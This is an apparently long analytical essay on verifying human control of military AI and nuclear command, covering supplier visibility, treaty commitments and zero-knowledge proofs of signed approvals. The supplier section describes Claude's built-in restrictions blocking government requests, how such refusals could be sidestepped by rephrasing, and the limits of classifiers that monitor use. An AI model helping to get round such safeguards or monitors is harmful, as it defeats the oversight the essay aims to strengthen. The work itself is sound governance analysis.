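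A senator who has read these reports could contradict a defence secretary who publicly claimed that the country had approved no autonomous weapons. But a report may have a classified annex, which the senator can't quote in public. The lists also cover only approvals and deployments, so they can show that the K4 has an autonomous mode but not who decided on a strike in March. Foreign governments would have to believe that some legislators would expose their own armed forces. That is plausible where an opposition party sits on the committee, and much less so in Russia or China.

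Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, could examine individual strikes more closely. The Pentagon's inspector general can interview crews and compare approval records with shift rosters. However, the defence secretary can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others. This makes them useful for exposing a brigade's carelessness but unreliable for checking a policy the president supports.

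Whistleblowers can describe things that no document records, but a military can dispute their account, as Israel's did in the Lavender case. Tamper-evident logs would strengthen such testimony, which governments may dislike. If a crew member leaked the recording of a strike, the treaty organization could check it against the hash the state had deposited. A match would prove that the recording was genuine, even if the government called it a fake.

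### What an AI supplier can see

Companies that supply AI to armed forces might also notice when a system no longer has a human decision point. An unusual amount of detail about this became public in 2026 through a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War.

The department had been using Anthropic's language model, Claude, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using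 Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have split over the two designations, which rest on different laws. A federal court in California ruled against the government on one in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic petitioned again on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

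Anthropic could not have known whether the department was keeping to the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the restriction on autonomous warfare as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, see what the department's users typed, or change or shut down a model after delivery. The government version of Claude scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could influence the model's operation only before deployment.

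That influence has some effect. The appeals court majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But the supplier would not learn of a refusal on a classified computer. Refusals would also be easy to avoid in many cases, because a request to find the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether it comes from an analyst or from a drone's firing program.

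Asking questions can be risky for a supplier too. Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, gave as one reason for the designation that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. The questioning turned out to be a comment by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government later backed away from that concern in the California case. An army has obvious reasons to refuse a supplier live access to its systems, but a supplier without that access can testify to almost nothing.

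OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department in late February, says that it kept more access. The terms appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

| | Anthropic, according to the California court | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On platforms run by the department's partners | Only on cloud servers, never on the weapon |
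| View of requests | None | Classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses |
| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards |
| Staff | No part in operational use | Engineers and researchers with security clearance |

OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which include a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It could observe more than Anthropic. If the department sent thousands of drone images an hour and asked for target coordinates, a classifier might well flag the requests.

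But OpenAI's servers handle only the request and the answer. If the answer is "armoured vehicle, 300 metres north of the bridge", an officer may read it and think for ten minutes, or a program may pass it straight to a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its link, but a drone with a good connection can receive targets from a distant server. A delay of a second or two hardly matters when the target is a parked truck.

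Even if OpenAI could see every use of its system, it might struggle to prove a breach of contract. The contract forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so an attack without one might break OpenAI's publicly stated red line but not the contract. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules in force when it was signed, which protects the agreement if those rules are later loosened but doesn't make them any stricter.

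Staff who saw a clear breach could not publish classified evidence of it. OpenAI could end the contract, and outsiders would notice, but would have to guess whether the cause was a forbidden attack or a dispute over money. The department could also replace OpenAI. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

A supplier could still provide a second record without watching operations live. Its server could sign a receipt for every answer, containing the time and a hash of the text, and deposit the receipts with a treaty organization. If a receipt shows that the server returned a target's coordinates at 14:02:04, but the state's log shows that an officer studied them for half a minute and approved them at 14:02:05, one of the records must be wrong. This would work only for AI that a company runs on its own servers, because an army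 that downloads a free model and installs it on its own drones has no supplier to sign receipts.

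## Human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have publicly endorsed human control over them, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. It lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea. The seven statements are worded differently, and the wording determines how much each state could hand to software without breaking its promise.

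In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They pledged to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Because the sentence includes "informing", it covers the warning and advice that reach a leader as well as the order itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out that the paper never mentions AI (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Read literally, the promise therefore applies to any kind of automation.

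In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi says the United States spent about two years persuading China to make this statement. Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, does not call it an agreement. He describes it as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of a meeting.

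| Text | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Unclear | "Human political control" at all times | Unclear |
| Joint paper, August 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Implied | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes, by "positive human actions" |
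| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | No | Humans keep "ultimate responsibility" | "Relevant" weapons stay "under human control" |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Humans play "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |

Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, it also endorsed the broader wording of the 2022 paper, which the summit repeated.

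The American act says that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's orders. A president who believed a computer's false warning and ordered a launch would still comply with the act if people turned the keys. The 2026 report contains a promise of a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions but drops the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" them. The older wording requires a person for every critical step, but a single officer who reads a computer's conclusions to the president might satisfy the new wording.

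The newest statement covers more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A fuller quotation adds that AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). It is therefore unclear whether the understanding covers smaller actions, such as a drone strike on one truck. According to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

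### An empty log

An examiner of drone strikes can sample 60 records from thousands, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A log of nuclear engagements would therefore be empty whether a state had kept its promise of human control or secretly given the launch decision to a computer. A review after a launch would come too late to prevent the harm.

Some records exist even in peacetime, because early-warning sensors raise false alarms and crews practise launches. A log of alarms could show how long officers took to reject each one and what else they consulted, but it would also reveal to an enemy what triggers false alarms. Records of exercises are less sensitive but also less informative, as with drone crews.

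Inspections of nuclear command systems face even more resistance than inspections of drones. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, radios and people that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. An enemy who knew exactly how orders travel could plan to cut them off, and a government that feared this might launch sooner in a crisis. The worry is realistic because Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

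A rival therefore needs assurance before any launch, and it needs it about the whole path from the first alarm to the missile.

### Warning

Early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track possible launches, and AI could change how they process, check and present the information, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. A human can formally stay in charge by confirming each warning, but an officer who sees only the software's conclusion has little basis for judging whether it is correct.

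In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data that a real attack would produce. Recognizing the error required information from outside that data, and an officer without such information would have been fooled too.

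A rough calculation shows why officers need outside knowledge to judge an alarm. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. On a quiet day, when the chance of a real attack is one in a million, an alarm has only a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of attack is one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. An officer who knows whether there is a crisis can take this into account. But if software has already included political reporting in a single confidence score, the officer may unknowingly count the crisis twice.

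The software that misleads the officer may not belong to the nuclear system. Shanahan worries that output from AI used in ordinary intelligence work, such as a language model that summarizes reports, could reach nuclear planners with no label showing where it came from. In a speech a year later, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he warned that AI might do more harm by shaping what commanders believe than by gaining direct authority over the weapons.

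### Advice

Once leaders accept that an attack may be under way, advisers give them options. A program could recommend targets, estimate casualties and discard plans it rates as ineffective. A president who picks one of three options has made a human decision, even if software had already rejected forty others, including waiting. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, writes that advocates of automation might want such a menu of countermoves.

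It is hard to establish how close any country is to this. According to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to its mission because it helps interpret large amounts of data. That does not mean AI drafts nuclear options. Lin writes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into formal nuclear decision-making.

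Leaders might also choose not to defer to a machine. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, ran a table-top exercise on a nuclear crisis for the US State Department. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that the players discounted the AI's advice and trusted human sources more. They suspect that the players' unfamiliarity with such tools may explain this, in which case the distrust could fade as officials get used to them. The exercise is a poor guide to how a president in 2030 would react after years of using AI every day.

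### Decision

All the promises cover the launch stage in some way, and it is the easiest stage to keep under human control. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch. A leader could still approve many strikes at once. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already near their targets choose when and how to strike. The United States has no such nuclear weapons, and Vaddi was thinking several decades ahead.

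This resembles the launch of a Harpy, except that the first approval could start a nuclear war. The American wording covers decisions "to initiate" and to terminate the use of nuclear weapons, which arguably leaves out every strike in between. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the interview, accepts that gap, insisting that a human make the initial decision but expecting people to delegate later ones, possibly to AI.

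### Transmission

Lin notes that in every known system a human chain of command carries the leader's order to the weapons. Software could still route the message, assign targets to missiles, or send the order itself. The people at the end of the chain would be in a weak position to object, because a valid launch code does not prove that a president made the decision. Two officers could turn their keys on a program's order, believing they were obeying a person.

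Governments have some reason to suspect each other of automating nuclear launch, because the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on a launch order if Soviet leaders were dead.

### Agreed definitions

The easiest improvement would be for governments to clarify what they have promised. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions are "critical" to informing or executing a nuclear decision. The United States and China also use the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) differently. American doctrine counts planning, warning and decision-making as functions of NC3, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. A joint promise to keep AI out of "NC3" would therefore cover different things in the two countries.

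Defining "critical" would reveal no secrets and would make a later breach easier to recognize. If the definition included confirming an attack, for example, an insider who saw the human confirmation step removed would know that the state had broken its commitment. The obstacle is political. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them, but this objection is circular if governments also refuse to define them. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association had found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

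### Exchanges on doctrine and failures

States could also tell each other how they make nuclear decisions and how they try to prevent mistakes. Some of this is already public. India announced in 2003 that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorize nuclear use. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that states go further and share standards for testing AI in nuclear systems. Technical experts at their workshops thought states could do this without revealing sensitive methods.

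Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose replacing the focus on a human in the loop with a numerical limit on risk, an approach borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power stations. States might agree, for example, to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year. Engineers would trace each chain of failures and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a system falsely reports an attack once in ten years, backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, and officers miss it one time in 100. The risk is one in a million per year (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01), ten times the limit. If the officers rely on the same software and therefore miss the error half the time, the risk rises to one in 20,000.

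The exercise would be useful inside a government because it exposes checks that only look independent, but it is much less useful as a promise to a rival. Saltini and Pan object that nobody can easily verify a human in the loop, but outsiders could not verify these probabilities either, and there have been very few nuclear crises from which to estimate them. Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

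### Functions barred to AI

A short list of forbidden uses would avoid arguments about what "human control" means. Kimball wants warning software kept physically disconnected from launch systems and AI kept out of choosing nuclear targets. Su and colleagues propose banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover any autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise call a nuclear drone conventional.

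The ban on autonomous delivery would be the easiest item to monitor, because a large uncrewed submarine needs a dock and sea trials that others could observe. Russia would probably object to this ban, since it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Only insiders could reveal a breach of a ban on AI in target selection, because the evidence would be files on a classified computer.

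States might also want to break such a ban. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Automating retaliation would remove the chance that a leader loses their nerve. A state with this motive would have to disclose its system, because an automatic threat deters only those who know about it. The greater concern is that a government that fears the sudden death of its leaders might secretly automate retaliation as insurance.

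### Notice of major changes

A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. It worked well because each side could watch the launch and compare it with the notice. If a state gave notice that it had put AI into its warning system, other states would have nothing to compare the notice with, and they couldn't tell a state that hides its changes from one that makes none. States would also have to decide which changes are significant enough to report, since reporting every update to 100 systems that are each updated monthly would produce 1,200 notices a year.

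Governments have more reason to notify each other of faults. A government whose warning software has failed wants its rival to know that a sudden alert is a mistake, and the rival wants to believe it. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported an agreement on such a channel in September, which Washington and Beijing may be able to build on.

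### Visits and demonstrations

For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado, because both governments feared that the date change would disrupt their computers. The Russians saw processed data in a room set up for the purpose, not in the real command centre.

Governments could do the same with AI by building a demonstration console from non-operational equipment. Foreign experts could feed it a false attack, like the tape of 1979, and see whether the officer at the console has another source to consult and enough time to use it. This would show whether the designers had thought about the problem, but not whether the console in the real command post runs the same software, because a state could build an excellent demonstration model just for visitors. Wehsener and colleagues rank official public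 statements as the easiest measures and testing standards backed by inspections as the most demanding.

### Sharing safety technology

A lock that keeps a rogue officer from using a Russian weapon also protects Americans, so rivals can gain from helping each other with safety. Su and colleagues cite past cooperation on permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, as a model. They date this cooperation to the 1980s, but by most accounts American officials began describing the locks publicly as early as 1962, partly hoping Moscow would install its own. The officials could explain the idea without revealing circuits or codes.

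Advice on software design would raise less suspicion than handing over hardware. When the United States helped Pakistan secure its arsenal after 2001, the press reported that Pakistan feared American devices inside the warheads might contain a hidden off switch. One government could instead publish a design in which the warning computer can send data to an officer's screen but has no connection to the launch network, and another could build the system from its own parts.

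If the Soviet Union installed good locks on its nuclear weapons, the United States benefited even without proof of them. Shared AI safeguards can likewise make an accident less likely, but a rival cannot tell whether anyone uses them.

### The value of a promise nobody can check

The cheap-talk argument applies almost completely to a promise of human control if nobody can detect when it is false. Defenders of such promises reply that they also influence the people who make them. McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, and Pentagon officials finding the idea odd and asking why anyone would do that. The promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because those officials had more pressing concerns. Congress then wrote a version of it into law, and the Trump administration repeated it in 2026. An engineer designing a new command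 system can now cite the promise when a manager wants to remove a human step.

The promise may matter more as AI improves. In 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces called it "currently impractical" to replace humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because his forces had not yet fully studied the technology. That reason will no longer apply once they have. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) also says the 2024 promise is valuable because it shows that major powers can agree on the subject at all.

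Critics fear that the promise of human control makes people feel safer than they are. Saltini and Pan call it "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the risk of accidental launch below a set limit. A government might add AI to its warning systems more freely because a human still makes the final decision. Su and colleagues heard in private meetings that some officials from countries without nuclear weapons also object that praising human control may suggest a nuclear attack is acceptable if a human orders it. A sentence on nuclear weapons was dropped from the American declaration on military AI in 2023 after such doubts were raised.

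*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself, though they have not formally renounced it. These disavowals are probably sincere, since few leaders want to give up the power to launch. The danger of false confidence is therefore greatest at the stages that the Biden–Xi sentence leaves out. That sentence gives an engineer no guidance on handling a false alarm from another training tape. The 2022 paper at least implies that somebody must be able to check with the radar stations before the alarm reaches the president.

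## Proving compliance without revealing military secrets

Most checks on human control eventually conflict with military secrecy. A full recording of a drone attack would show an examiner what the operator saw, how long the operator looked and what the commander had allowed, but an enemy could use the same recording to evade the next attack.

### What a full record would expose

In the attack by drone 417 on 12 March, the operator marked the truck at 14:01:38 and pressed the fire control 27 seconds later. An enemy who collected 300 such logs might find that crews rarely take less than 25 seconds, and tell its drivers never to stay in the open for more than 20. Some of the secrets in a record lose their value within days, while others keep it for decades:

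| Part of the record | What an enemy could learn | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the target and the drone | Where the army is operating | Hours or days |
| Flight paths and number of drones | Tactics | Months, until the army changes them |
| Time of each step | How long a target has to escape | Years, because staffing and procedures change slowly |
| Limits in the order | Rules of engagement, such as how close to a school crews may fire | Until the army changes the rules |
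| The software's suggestions | Which vehicles or camouflage it fails to recognize | Until engineers retrain it, and sometimes longer |
| Video | How far the camera sees, especially at night | As long as the camera is in service, perhaps 20 years |
| Reason for choosing the target | An informer or a tapped telephone | Decades, in the case of an informer |
| Voices, hands and key numbers | Who the operators are | The rest of their lives |

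A single record may be harmless. But if the software missed trucks under one type of netting in 40 out of 50 recordings, an enemy with access to the records would know which netting to buy.

### Why openness can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of exposing military secrets through monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather use what it learns to attack or arm than keep the agreement.

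Some invented numbers show how their model works. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 point a year, has a 20% chance of success and is worth 50 points if it succeeds. The expected gain from cheating is 9 points (0.2 × 50 − 1). If others discover the programme, the state loses the agreement, which is worth 20 points to it. In the model, everybody notices a successful programme, and monitors catch an unsuccessful one with probability *t*. The state gains nothing by cheating if its expected loss, 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*), is at least 9, so *t* must be at least about 31%. Now suppose that any monitoring that raises *t* above 25% would also show the other side how to win a war. No level of openness can then both deter cheating and protect the state's security, so the two states go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

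A hidden software setting makes the first condition harder to meet. Other states may never notice that an army has switched off a human decision point, so only monitoring could expose it. With the same numbers, the required chance of detection rises to 45% (9 ÷ 20).

The theory can explain Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

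States also hide weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. An army whose officers approve targets in 20 seconds might refuse to show inspectors its logs for a similar reason.

Armed forces can exaggerate the danger that inspections will expose secrets. Before the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military resisted inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. The Americans had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They settled for less access and a sensor at one factory, which showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. How much inspections threaten security therefore depends partly on how well they are designed.

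Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but none of the cases involved a weapon that a software setting could switch to a forbidden use.

### Whether the pessimism carries over to human control

Political scientists have since found that two properties of a technology affect how much proving compliance conflicts with protecting military secrets. One is how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. The other is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see many other secrets. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship. A civilian uranium plant looks much like a military one, but uranium plants are separate from the rest of the military, so states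 have been able to let inspectors in.

Technologies that are used everywhere, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, fall into a "dead zone" where states need intrusive inspections but cannot accept them because they would reveal military secrets. Of the 24 weapon technologies studied, five fall into this zone, including drones and cyber weapons. The only significant agreement on any of the five is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

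The research compared military uses with civilian ones, but both problems are at least as severe for human control. The drone with two settings looks the same in either, and an army may use the same cameras, radios and software in dozens of other systems. The pessimistic conclusion therefore seems right for inspections of the weapon and for any scheme in which a state hands over complete records.

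Proving a narrow claim about a record need not expose a weapon's capabilities. Whether a valid signature reached a drone before it launched a missile, for example, is unrelated to how well the drone's camera sees at night. If a state can prove the first without revealing the second, most of the conflict between verification and secrecy disappears. For technologies in the dead zone, the same research similarly recommends regulating what states do with them instead of what they own, though other states can then react only after the damage.

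States have also accepted a good deal of exposure in the past. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. But states made those disclosures in peacetime, and a base can't move overnight as a drone crew can. Baker's cautious optimism about AI also concerns thousands of specialized chips in data centres, and depends on methods of protecting secrets that engineers still have to develop.

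Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### Showing only part of the record

The simplest protection is for the state to deposit hashes of its records and keep the records itself, as in the glass-box scheme. Short entries need random padding, just as a weapon's settings file does. An area 100 kilometres on each side contains only four million squares of 50 metres, so a laptop could work out an unpadded target position from its hash within seconds. With 128 random bits added, no computer could try all the combinations. The state has to store those bits as carefully as the record, because without them nobody can later confirm what the hash covered.

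Delaying disclosure is almost as simple. Altmann's delay of about a year would protect positions and many tactics, but it would not hide the quality of a camera that will be in service for another 19 years, or protect an informer who still lives in the same town. A delay long enough to protect those would be useless to an examiner, because most of the officers would have retired.

A state could also release only selected items from an order. For order 93, it would hash the commander's role, the target, the time limit and every other item separately, each with its own random number, and then combine the hashes into one deposited code. Later it could reveal the role and the time limit, and give only hashes for the rest. An examiner could confirm that the revealed items came from the original order without learning the target. Items that are harmless individually can still reveal secrets together,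 since 300 pairs of approval and launch times would show how fast the crews work. The state and the treaty organization should agree beforehand which items to open, or the state will choose the flattering ones.

A trusted intermediary, such as a laboratory in a neutral country, could look at everything and report only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that in principle this removes the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. But the state seeking verification may fear that the intermediary will conceal violations, and the state being inspected may fear that enemy spies will infiltrate it. The second fear is reasonable, since spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, and a laboratory that held combat recordings from several armies would be a target for many intelligence services.

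The state might prefer to keep the recording and let examiners watch it in a secure room, without phones or notebooks. This prevents copying, but examiners remember what they see. If they can recognize a driver's face in footage shot at night from four kilometres away, they learn how capable the camera is. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a review of a method for inspecting nuclear warheads, notes that experts generally treat letting an inspector see sensitive data as equivalent to handing it over.

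Blurring the video would help, but the blurred file would no longer match the deposited hash. Cryptographers have built proofs that a shrunken photograph comes from a signed original, and a similar proof might link a blurred video to its source. The proof would take a lot of computation, because 27 seconds of video contain several hundred frames.

### Proving a claim with the record closed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). A small example shows how it can work.

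Marleau and colleagues explain such a proof with an exchange about square roots. In a simplified version, a state claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The number is 10, because 10² = 100 and 100 − 77 = 23, but the state does not reveal it.

1. The state picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25, to the examiner.
2. The examiner asks at random for either the number itself or the number multiplied by the secret.
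3. The state answers 5 or 50.
4. The examiner checks the answer. If it is 5, its square must be 25. If it is 50, its square (2,500) must leave the same remainder after division by 77 as 25 × 23 (575). Both leave 36.

A state that doesn't know the secret can prepare for one of the two questions but not for both, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing it. If every round uses new random numbers, a bluffing state has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. The examiner never gets both answers in the same round, so it cannot divide 50 by 5 to find the secret. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could find this secret by trying every number up to 77.

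More elaborate proofs work for any computation, because they can confirm each logical step of a program without revealing the data.

### A proof for 310 attacks

Suppose a state carried out 310 attacks with its K4 drones last year. It wants to prove that a valid signed approval preceded every weapon release, without revealing any targets or times.

Each drone's glass box makes two entries per attack, one when the signed order arrives and one when a sensor detects the release. Every entry includes a random number and is linked to the previous entry in a hash chain. The state deposits the resulting codes with the treaty organization as it goes along. At the end of the year, it runs a published program on its closed records. For every release, the program tests whether:

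- the entries match the deposited codes
- the signature on the order fits a public key on the deposited list of commanders
- the order names this drone, and the drone aimed within the permitted distance of the target
- the order comes before the release in the chain and had not expired
- no other release used the same order

The program outputs only "yes" or "no". The zero-knowledge proof shows that the state ran this exact program on the deposited records and got "yes". The examiner learns that there were 310 recorded releases and that all passed, but not where or when they happened or who approved them. If any release came before its order, the program would output "no", and the state could not produce a valid proof of "yes".

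If a console deposits a code within a minute of every shot, to leave no time for staging false records, anyone watching the traffic can tell when attacks happen. To avoid this, each console could send one code every minute, or 1,440 a day, nearly all of them for empty entries. The program would then need to check that no "empty" entry hid an attack, for example by comparing the entries with a shot count signed by the glass box.

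Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. In 2015 Marleau and colleagues wrote that it could take hours or days to prove knowledge of a message with a particular hash. In 2024 Google researchers reported that a phone could prove in 1.2 seconds that its user held a validly signed identity document, without revealing the rest of the document. The proof for a K4 attack needs roughly comparable work, with a few hashes and one or two signature checks. At that speed, a phone could produce proofs for the 310 attacks in about six minutes, and for the 13,000 targets from the first month of the Iran war in a little over four hours. The test for reused orders would add some time.

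Proofs about AI models take much more computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters, though that figure is now mainly of historical interest. A proof of human approval doesn't require a proof about the AI model, because the program checks signatures and doesn't have to rerun the AI that recognized the truck.

### What the examiner still has to trust

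The proof covers only what the devices recorded. It would still succeed if the sensors had missed 20 shots or a targeting program held the commander's key, so examiners have to trust the launch sensor, the glass box and the way the state issues keys. They also have to check that the published program tests the right things. Some types of proof are set up with secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps a copy of those numbers can forge proofs.

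Even if the devices' records are accurate, the proof goes no further than the third of the five claims about a human decision, which is that an authorized person gave the command. The state could also prove that the picture was on the screen for at least 20 seconds each time. But to judge whether that was long enough, an examiner would have to see the video, which is among the things the state most wants to hide.

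### The same problem with nuclear warheads

Governments have tried for decades to solve a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the container holds a real warhead. The most direct way to check is to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design.

The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. The state that owns the warhead (the host) must be sure the device doesn't store or transmit secrets, and the inspector must be sure it doesn't show green for a fake warhead. Each side would like to be the last to examine the device, because the host can tamper with it if left alone with it before the measurement, and it may still contain secret data if the inspector takes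 it apart afterward. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, warn that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and hard for either side to approve.

The Trilateral Initiative brought together Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, it aimed to let the two states place classified forms of material from weapons under IAEA monitoring. Their experts specified a device that would measure neutrons and gamma rays behind an information barrier. The device had to allow calibration with unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the real objects.

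The experts also drafted a model legal agreement. After elections in both countries, the new governments decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away", as Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the project, put it. Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

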